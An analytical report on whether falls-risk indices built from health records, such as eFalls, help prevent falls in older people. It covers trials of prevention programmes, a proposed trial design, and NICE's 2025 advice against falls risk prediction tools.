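The study uses a regression discontinuity design rather than randomising patients. It compares people whose scores are just above the alert threshold with people just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the alert, so a sudden drop in falls at the threshold would be good evidence that the alert caused it. The design cannot measure the effect on people far above the threshold, who have the highest risk.

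The study may also be too small to find a realistic effect. The researchers planned for a difference of 10 percentage points in falls, from a starting risk of about 25%. A 38% reduction in that risk is 9.5 points, so the plan assumes that almost every flagged patient attends and gets the full benefit. Only 3.4% of flagged visits had led to a booking by April 2023. At that rate, the expected difference is about 0.3 points, so a finding of no effect on falls would provide almost no evidence about whether the clinic works.

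The study was still recruiting in February 2026, according to CenterWatch's *Effectiveness of an Automated Falls-Risk Screening and Referral Tool*. Tundra Space's *Preventing Future Falls in Older Adult ED Patients* lists a planned enrollment of 30,000 patients at three sites and a completion date of August 2026. The team does not appear to have published results on falls yet.

### What prevention achieves without an index

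Two large trials used simple screening questions to find people at risk, then tested whether the care that followed prevented falls. MDedge's *Fall Injury Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* describes STRIDE, which randomised 86 primary care practices in ten American health systems. In half of them, specially trained nurses assessed people aged 70 and over who had screened positive, and drew up a plan with each of them. The rate of serious fall injuries was 8% lower in these practices than in the others, but the confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction to a 6% increase.

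PreFIT randomised 63 general practices in England, with 9,803 patients aged 70 and over. All practices posted advice about falls to their patients. Two-thirds also sent a screening questionnaire and offered people at higher risk either an exercise programme or a multifactorial assessment. Neither offer reduced fractures compared with advice alone.

In both trials, the comparison group also received some information about falls, which may have narrowed the difference between groups. But a health system considering an index would face the same choice between an expensive programme for some people and a leaflet for everyone.

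Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. Its review, *Do multifactorial approaches (those tailored to a person’s individual risk factors)*, covers 110 studies and 48,919 people living at home. Compared with usual care, tailored programmes may slightly reduce the number of falls and the chance of falling repeatedly, but may make little or no difference to whether someone falls at all. Compared with falls advice or education, they offer no extra benefit and probably lead to slightly more falls. The reviewers have only moderate to very low confidence in these findings, partly because results varied between studies and participants usually knew which treatment they were getting.

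Lianne Wood and Cynthia Swarnalatha of the University of Exeter led the review. In Dementia Researcher's *Falls Prevention in Older People* (2026), Swarnalatha argues that good education and encouraging people to exercise are simpler and may help most. The evidence is firmer for exercise than for tailored programmes. The British Geriatrics Society's *NFPCG evidence briefing* cites a 2019 Cochrane review that found high-certainty evidence that well-designed exercise programmes reduce the rate of falls.

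These findings weaken the case for using an index to choose people for a full assessment. An index is most valuable when a treatment is effective but too expensive to offer to everyone. If a leaflet or a short course works about as well, a health system can give it to all older residents and has less need to predict who will fall. An index is most likely to remain useful for supervised exercise, which works but has limited places.

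The trials did not specifically select people at very high predicted risk, and they provide no direct evidence that tailored programmes would do better in that group. The programmes might do better, but there are reasons to expect the opposite.

### High risk and high benefit

A person's expected benefit is their risk of falling multiplied by the share of that risk the programme removes. For example, a man with advanced Parkinson's disease might have a 40% risk that exercise can reduce by only 5%, or 2 percentage points. A woman with a 15% risk, weak legs and no other serious illness might reduce hers by 30%, or 4.5 points. Ranking by risk would put him first, although she would benefit more from the exercise.

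The Wisconsin protocol suggests that such cases may be common. Hekman and colleagues list reasons why the clinic might not see a referred patient, including hospice care, memory care, immobility, and a condition "too advanced to benefit". Others are already having physiotherapy. The records that give these people high scores may also indicate that the clinic can do little for them. In Texas, clinicians were less likely to connect patients with several illnesses to exercise, perhaps for the same reason.

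But risk is still a useful guide when it differs greatly between people. In Bradford, 10.5% of severely frail people had a recorded fall or fracture, compared with 0.6% of fit people. Even if a programme reduced risk by only 5% in the first group and by 38% in the second, it would lower risk by about 0.5 percentage points for each severely frail person and 0.2 for each fit person. The problem arises mainly when choosing among people who are all at fairly high risk. eSTEPS also provides weak evidence that the oldest patients can benefit, since the drop in injuries was mainly among those over 75, although subgroup results are often unreliable.

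To predict benefit directly, researchers need data from people who did and did not get the programme, ideally assigned at random. They can then estimate how much the programme changes the risk of falling for a given kind of patient. A model trained on ordinary health records can be used to estimate only how likely patients are to fall, given the care they happened to receive.

SHAP values have the same limit. They show which predictors moved the score, but not whether changing those predictors would prevent a fall. In the Basque study, having a caregiver raised the predicted risk, but taking the caregiver away would probably make a fall more likely. Other important predictors, such as age or an earlier hip fracture, cannot be changed.

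A sedative is a harder case because the drug can cause falls. Suppose a woman's predicted risk is 16%, and deleting the sedative from her record lowers it to 10%. Stopping the drug might not lower her actual risk by 6 points, because some of that difference may come from the illness or poor sleep that led to the prescription, and those problems would remain. Only a study of people who stop the drug can show how much their risk changes.

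Explanations can still help a clinician decide where to start. Song and colleagues built a prototype that links each patient's risk factors to preventive treatments. This is sensible if each link rests on separate evidence that the treatment works, rather than on how much the factor contributes to the score. A tool can also be designed to target a treatable cause. *Effects of a clinical decision support system and patient portal* (de Wildt, van de Loo and colleagues, 2023) describes a cluster-randomised trial of a system for preventing medication-related falls in older people who have already fallen.

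### Evidence from hospital wards

Studies on hospital wards provide only indirect evidence about population indices. Ward nurses can respond within minutes, while a population index depends on someone contacting a person at home and on that person's efforts over several months.

Emory Healthcare in Atlanta reported fewer falls and injuries on one pilot ward after it installed an AI system, and has since expanded the system to five more hospitals. The system uses a light-based sensor, not a records-based index, to detect movements that suggest a patient is about to get out of bed. Gaddipati estimates it can warn staff 30 to 60 seconds ahead. Health Data Management describes a quality-improvement project and mentions no control group, so the drop could have come from the sensor, new working routines or chance. If Emory chose the ward because it had an unusually bad year, falls would probably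 have declined anyway.

*Evaluation of an approach to clinical decision support for preventing inpatient falls* evaluated a machine-learning tool that did use patients' records. Falls and injuries both dropped, but only the drop in injuries was statistically significant. Among patients aged 65 and over, there were 0.16 fewer injuries per 1,000 hospital days before adjustment and 1.03 fewer after it. Adjustment made the effect about six times larger, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, also mention an inpatient tool that was followed by a small early drop in falls but no consistent long-term effect.

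Education is among the better-supported ways to prevent falls in hospital, as it is for people living at home. Cochrane's *How effective are interventions designed to reduce falls in older people* reviewed 55 hospital studies with 104,474 participants and found that tailored education for staff, patients and families probably reduces falls. Multifactorial programmes probably do too, although the results are also consistent with no effect or a slight increase in falls.

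### Harms of flagging people

The most visible harm is the extra work for clinicians. The Texas alert appeared when they opened a patient's record, sometimes before the visit had begun, and they had to respond before continuing. A deferred alert returned after 30 days, and a cancelled one returned when someone reopened the record of that visit. Reisler and colleagues suggest that this timing contributed to the many cancellations.

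Most clinicians received few alerts. The 244 in the study averaged about 22 patients with an alert in a year, but one had 295 eligible visits, more than one per working day. The larger concern is that every new alert takes attention away from the existing ones. A doctor who gets used to dismissing alerts about falls may also dismiss one about a dangerous drug combination. In the Boston practices, medical assistants handled a reminder that did not interrupt anyone, which may be a better arrangement.

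Telling patients that they are at high risk of falling can harm them. They may become anxious and stop going out, and the loss of exercise can weaken their legs and make a fall more likely. This could matter more with an index than with a questionnaire, because the result may arrive in an unexpected letter, with nobody present to explain it. Cochrane describes the unwanted effects of multifactorial and multiple-component programmes as generally mild, but that finding does not cover people who receive a high score and never get any help, who made up most of those flagged in Texas and Wisconsin.

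An index can also make care worse for people it does not flag. If a clinic fills its limited places from a ranked list, a person whose family doctor noticed an unsteady walk may wait longer. A clinician may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance and not ask about falls. This reassurance would often have been false with the Korean CatBoost model, which did not flag 2,012 of the 5,555 people who were injured within three months.

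### The trial that is missing

No published trial appears to have tested whether an index built from administrative data prevents falls. For the Alberta model, there is only a simulation of possible savings, and there is no such trial of eFalls, which uses general-practice records. *Digital Health Interventions for Falls Prevention in Older People*, a review from October 2026, describes the evidence on AI in falls prevention as still developing and calls for more work on external validation, bias and integration into health systems before anyone can recommend clinical adoption.

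A useful trial would have to show both that contacting high-risk people prevents falls and that the index identifies better candidates than a simple rule does. If the trial compared the index only with usual care, any reduction in falls might be due entirely to the exercise classes.

A health authority could run such a trial by making two lists of equal length before it contacts anyone. The first would contain the residents over 65 with the highest predicted risks. The second would contain those selected by a simple rule, such as a recorded fall in the past year, with the oldest people first. Many people would appear on both lists and be invited either way, so the comparison depends on those who appear on only one.

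The authority would then randomise everyone on either list to be offered a supervised exercise programme immediately, or to receive usual care and be offered the programme a year later. If the programme prevented more falls per invitation among people only on the index's list than among people only on the other list, the index would be the better way to choose whom to invite. The data would also show which kinds of patients benefited, so researchers could begin to build a model that predicts benefit instead of risk.

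The main outcome should be the share of people with a fall or fracture that led to emergency or hospital care within 12 months. The analysis should include everyone randomised, whether or not they took part. *Telemedicine-Based Risk Program to Prevent Falls Among Older Adults* describes a trial that used a different safeguard. It randomised patients before screening them, so the screening results could not influence group assignment.

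A programme can change how often falls are recorded, so records alone would not be enough. The Texas tool, for example, encouraged clinicians to add fall-risk codes to patients' records. A random sample from each group should also report their falls every month, along with their fear of falling and how often they go out. That sample should include people with dementia, with carers helping them report. eSTEPS excluded people with cognitive impairment from its smaller sample, according to Veeva's *Electronic Strategies for Tailored Exercise to Prevent Falls*.

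The size of the trial depends mostly on how many people take part in the programme. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, using the earlier example in which flagged people have a 20% risk and the programme prevents a quarter of falls.

| Share of flagged people who take part | Risk with the offer | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
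| 16% | 19.2% | 39,000 |
| 34% | 18.3% | 8,300 |
| 100% | 15.0% | 900 |

A trial with two groups of 8,300 would include about 8% of the people the Alberta model covered in 2019, so a province could run one and follow most outcomes through its existing records. Comparing the two lists would require more people, because only those on just one list contribute to the comparison. If participation were as low as in Wisconsin, no realistic number would be enough. The authority should first run a pilot to find out how many people accept the offer, and improve the invitation and follow-up until at least a third of those flagged take part.

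## What guidelines say and where the tools are being adopted

A health authority in England that wanted to run such a trial would first have to address official advice against tools of this kind. NICE's *Falls* (NG249, 2025) tells clinicians: "Do not use falls risk prediction tools to predict a person's risk of falling." The guideline covers everyone aged 65 and over, and people aged 50 to 64 with a condition that makes falls more likely, such as Parkinson's disease, a stroke or a learning disability. NICE guidelines are not mandatory, but NICE expects professionals in England to take them fully into account.

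### Starting from a fall

NICE instead recommends asking people whether they have fallen in the past year, either when they come in after a fall or at a routine appointment. Its next recommendation depends mostly on their answer.

| Person | Recommended offer |
|---|---|
| Has fallen, and is frail, needed treatment for an injury, lost consciousness, could not get up alone or fell at least twice | Comprehensive falls assessment, and help with each risk factor it finds |
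| Has fallen once, meets none of those criteria, but has a gait or balance problem | Exercise programme, and possibly a check for hazards at home |
| Has fallen once, with no gait or balance problem | General health information and advice on physical activity |
| Has not fallen | General health information and advice on physical activity |
| Is in hospital or a care home | Comprehensive falls assessment, whether or not they have fallen |

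Under these rules, a severely frail 85-year-old who lives at home, takes a dozen medicines and has not fallen gets the same offer as a healthy 66-year-old. The committee agreed that it is useful to look for people with frailty or with gait or balance problems, as well as those who have already fallen, but in the final criteria, frailty and poor balance count only after a fall.

Under the 2022 world guidelines by Montero-Odasso and colleagues, clinicians also start by asking about falls, and use nearly the same list of warning signs to decide who needs a full assessment. For a more sensitive screen, they can also ask whether the person feels unsteady or worries about falling. The CDC's screening programme in the United States uses the same three questions, and a yes to any of them leads to further checks. A woman who has never fallen but feels unsteady would therefore be checked further in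 the US, but under NICE's criteria only if a clinician noticed a problem. The American approach reaches some people before their first fall, although Song and colleagues found that answers to three such questions predicted fall injuries only slightly better than chance. None of these guidelines starts from a score calculated from health records.

### The committee's reasons

NICE's committee judged the evidence on prediction tools to be of very low quality. It found that the tools were not sensitive or specific enough and that some were impractical. The committee agreed that it is "not possible to predict a fall with any accuracy", and that the tools can be a distraction because they sort people into high and low risk without any recommendation for what to do next.

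These reasons apply more to ward scores and balance tests than to a population index. The published explanation of the recommendation covers the Timed Up and Go test and wearable sensors, but not health records. The committee considered health records separately in NICE's *Evidence review D* (2024), which assesses how accurately electronic patient records identify people at risk of falling.

The version that NICE released for consultation in October 2024 included 11 studies, but not the Alberta model. Seven of the 11 were eFalls, the Maine model, the Wisconsin emergency-department models and four Dutch studies. The rest covered American nursing homes and senior-living communities, a hospital ward in Taiwan, and a frailty index for Medicare patients. Only eFalls came from the UK, and the committee questioned how well the other results would apply there.

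The results were hard to combine because the settings differed so much. Models trained with XGBoost, for example, had an AUC of 0.85 among 350 residents of senior-living communities and 0.57 on the Taiwanese ward. In one of the Dutch studies, adding the text of family doctors' notes to a model that used age, sex, diagnoses and medicines raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.709 to 0.718. The committee concluded that machine learning was at an early stage and that there was not enough evidence to support any of the tools.

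### How eFalls failed the test

The review used 0.70 as the level above which the committee might consider recommending a tool. eFalls passed on its c-statistic, which was 0.82 in Bradford. The committee also wanted sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without a fall whom the model correctly leaves out) to both reach 0.70 at the same cut-off, but they never did. The last two columns below are calculated from Bradford's base rate of 2.9%.

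| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | People invited per 1,000 | Invited people with a recorded fall or fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.82 | 194 | 19 (10%) |
| 14% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 121 | 14 (12%) |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 57 | 9 (15%) |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.97 | 35 | 6 (16%) |

eFalls probably failed only because the review had no results for cut-offs below 10%. At 10%, specificity is well above 0.70 and sensitivity is just short of it, so a slightly lower cut-off would probably have brought both above the line. If the scores of people who fall and people who do not each follow a bell curve, a model with a c-statistic of 0.82 can reach about 0.74 on both measures at once. The results start at 10% because that was the bottom of the range that clinicians had chosen as useful for eFalls.

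Reaching 0.70 on both sensitivity and specificity would not have made eFalls more useful. With both at 0.74, a service would invite about 270 of every 1,000 older people, and only 22 of those invited would have a recorded fall or fracture. A 20% cut-off falls far short of 0.70 on sensitivity, but it gives a small clinic a much better list. The 0.70 requirement makes some sense for a test meant to determine whether a person will fall, but it is a poor way to judge a tool used to fill a limited number of places.

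Some of the committee's other criticisms are stronger. eFalls overestimated risk in Bradford, and it predicts only falls that lead to hospital care. The review also found no studies of whether such a tool would be good value for money. One reason for the low quality rating is less convincing. It was that researchers had information about the predictors when they determined the outcome, but hospital staff coded the Bradford falls in 2019, before the eFalls formula was published, so no one's score could have influenced them.

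NICE did not hold asking about past falls to the same standard as the tools. The guideline cites "a few studies" in which a history of falls predicted later ones, and the committee's agreement that it is a good indicator, but gives no sensitivity or specificity.

In the Wakefield study of working-age adults, Chen and colleagues report that 210 of the 670 people who had a fall or fracture during the follow-up year already had a fall in their records, as did 2,100 of the 31,740 who had neither. These figures allow a rough check of a recorded fall as a prediction rule. Its sensitivity would be 0.31 and its specificity 0.93, so it would fail the committee's test more clearly than eFalls did at 10%. Asking people directly would pick up falls that the records miss, and results may differ in older people, but sensitivity would have to more than double to reach 0.70.

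### Does the advice cover an index built from records?

In the draft review, the committee agreed to make no recommendation about electronic patient records. It also agreed that existing advice against using prediction tools in hospitals should apply in all settings. These decisions are hard to reconcile because the resulting recommendation has no exception for tools that run on records. The guideline also does not define a "falls risk prediction tool".

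Read literally, the recommendation rules out eFalls. *Assessing for Falls Risk* (Hannah, 2025), a web page for care providers, reads it this way and warns especially against tools that assign a numerical score. Nothing in the wording supports the narrower possible reading, that NICE objects only to telling individuals whether they will fall and leaves open how a health system decides whom to contact.

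The wording did not change after the consultation. The medical magazine Pulse quoted the same sentence from the draft. According to the Royal College of Physicians, 38 organisations commented on that draft. NICE's *Update information* (2025) lists one later change, in May 2025, which clarified who should have an assessment in hospitals and care homes.

The draft review repeatedly calls for more research on models built from records, including in the UK, but none of the final guideline's six research recommendations concerns these models. One of the six is to study how accurately wearable devices identify people at risk.

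Andrew Clegg, a professor of geriatric medicine who worked on eFalls and leads the electronic frailty index, was a co-opted member of the committee. NICE's *Guideline Committee Interests Register* (2025) records that he was to withdraw when the committee made recommendations, because the evidence included the eFalls paper. This is an ordinary and sensible way to handle a conflict of interest, but it meant that the member who knew the tool best was not supposed to take part in the decision.

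### The developers' reply

Clegg and two other eFalls researchers co-wrote the Wakefield study, which responds directly to the guideline. Chen and colleagues argue that eFalls would work at the level of a whole health system. Where a service cannot assess everyone in depth, the index would help it choose whom to review first, and clinicians would still assess patients and decide on treatment. The researchers also want any such model checked locally before use.

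They describe NICE as advising against the "routine use of standalone" prediction tools, but the recommendation contains neither "routine" nor "standalone", and adding these words makes the advice sound milder than it is. They also say NICE gave this advice because there is a lack of evidence that the tools improve outcomes beyond a full assessment, whereas NICE's stated reasons are mainly about accuracy and practicality.

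Even so, the developers' main argument is sound, and NICE has accepted a similar one for another test. In NICE's *Consultation on draft guideline*, the physiotherapists' group AGILE suggested recommending a simple test of gait and balance, such as Timed Up and Go. NICE replied that the test does not predict a person's risk of falling, but may help identify people who need a more detailed assessment. The developers want to use eFalls for the same purpose. An index can be useful for this without being accurate for every person, as long as the people it selects are more likely to fall than those it leaves out.

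The reply also answers the objection about practicality, since software can calculate the score without taking up a clinician's time. It only partly answers the concern about distraction, because a score is still a distraction if nobody acts on it by doing an assessment, and nobody acted on most of the alerts in Texas and Wisconsin.

### Is it worth acting before the first fall?

Before the guideline appeared, Archer and colleagues had also argued that a service that waits for a fall acts too late for many people. In Wakefield, 460 of the 670 people with a fall or fracture (69%) had no earlier fall in their records, though some had probably fallen without telling a doctor. When the draft guideline came out, Professor Majeed similarly said in Pulse that many patients do not report a fall unless it causes a significant injury, so prevention programmes will miss some of those at risk.

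This is a weakness in NICE's criteria, but researchers have not yet shown that eFalls corrects it. They have tested eFalls separately in several groups, but not among people with no earlier fall. A history of falls is one of its 75 predictors, so it may rank people less well when none of them has fallen. That test would be easy to run on the Bradford data and would address the dispute more directly than another overall c-statistic.

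It is also uncertain how much these people would gain from help. NICE's committee noted that removing hazards from the home was more beneficial for people who had fallen in the past year, which supports starting with them. The evidence for exercise is broader. For people with a single fall and poor balance, the committee recommended going straight to exercise, because a full assessment was unlikely to find much else to treat. A service could do the same for people an index flags before their first fall, by checking their balance and offering a class to those who need one.

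Majeed warned that expanding exercise programmes and full assessments would require funding, logistical support and cooperation between healthcare teams. If a service cannot yet see everyone who has fallen, using an index to add people who have not fallen will only lengthen the queue. The service could instead use eFalls to decide which of the people who already qualify to see first.

### A frailty score that English practices already use

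According to NICE's draft review, every general practice in England must already use the electronic frailty index (eFI) or a similar tool to identify patients with moderate or severe frailty. The eFI is a score calculated from health records. Practices should offer severely frail patients a yearly medication review and, where clinically appropriate, a falls risk assessment. They should consider the same for moderately frail patients.

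The practice's obligations do not depend on a previous fall, so it should offer a falls risk assessment to a severely frail person who has not fallen. Under the falls guideline, the same person should be offered only general advice. The committee pointed out that the eFI is meant to identify frailty, not to predict falls. This distinction matters less in practice because frailty is closely related to falling. An American version of the index had a c-statistic of 0.79 for falls that caused an injury and an emergency visit.

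For an English practice, the realistic choice is between eFalls and a frailty score it already has. In Bradford, the 12% of older people who were severely frail had 43% of the recorded falls and fractures. An eFalls cut-off of 14% would have selected almost exactly the same number of people and included 48% of the falls and fractures. It would have identified between one and two more people with a recorded fall or fracture for every 1,000 older residents. The gain is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the 48% runs from 29% to 67%.

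Such a small gain may still be worthwhile, since eFalls uses much of the same information as the eFI and would cost little to run once installed. But a practice that does not yet offer assessments to its severely frail patients would probably prevent more falls by offering them than by switching to eFalls.

### Adoption of the other tools

Clinical Services Journal's *Using health records to predict patients' risk of falling* reports that the eFalls team hoped the model would be built into the record systems of UK general practices, and wanted to work with policymakers. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues still described their work as exploring whether such use was feasible, which suggests it had not become routine. NICE's committee likewise noted that services do not commonly use electronic records to flag people at risk of falls.

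NICE's advice is not binding in Canada, so it would not prevent Alberta from using its own model, but the published evidence for that model comes only from past records. Clinicians already use the Wisconsin alert with patients.

In 2025, the year NICE published its advice, the NHS began rolling out a prediction tool from Cera, a home-care company. The tool uses home-care data, so evidence about it would not apply to an index that covers all older residents, or vice versa. Its announced accuracy was 97%. If that is the share of all predictions that were correct, the tool could be no better than predicting that nobody will fall. If it means the tool identified 97% of the people who fell, the result would be far more impressive, provided the tool did not also flag most of those who did not fall. A service considering the tool should ask how many clients it flags each week, how many of them fall,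 and how many falls happen among the people it does not flag.
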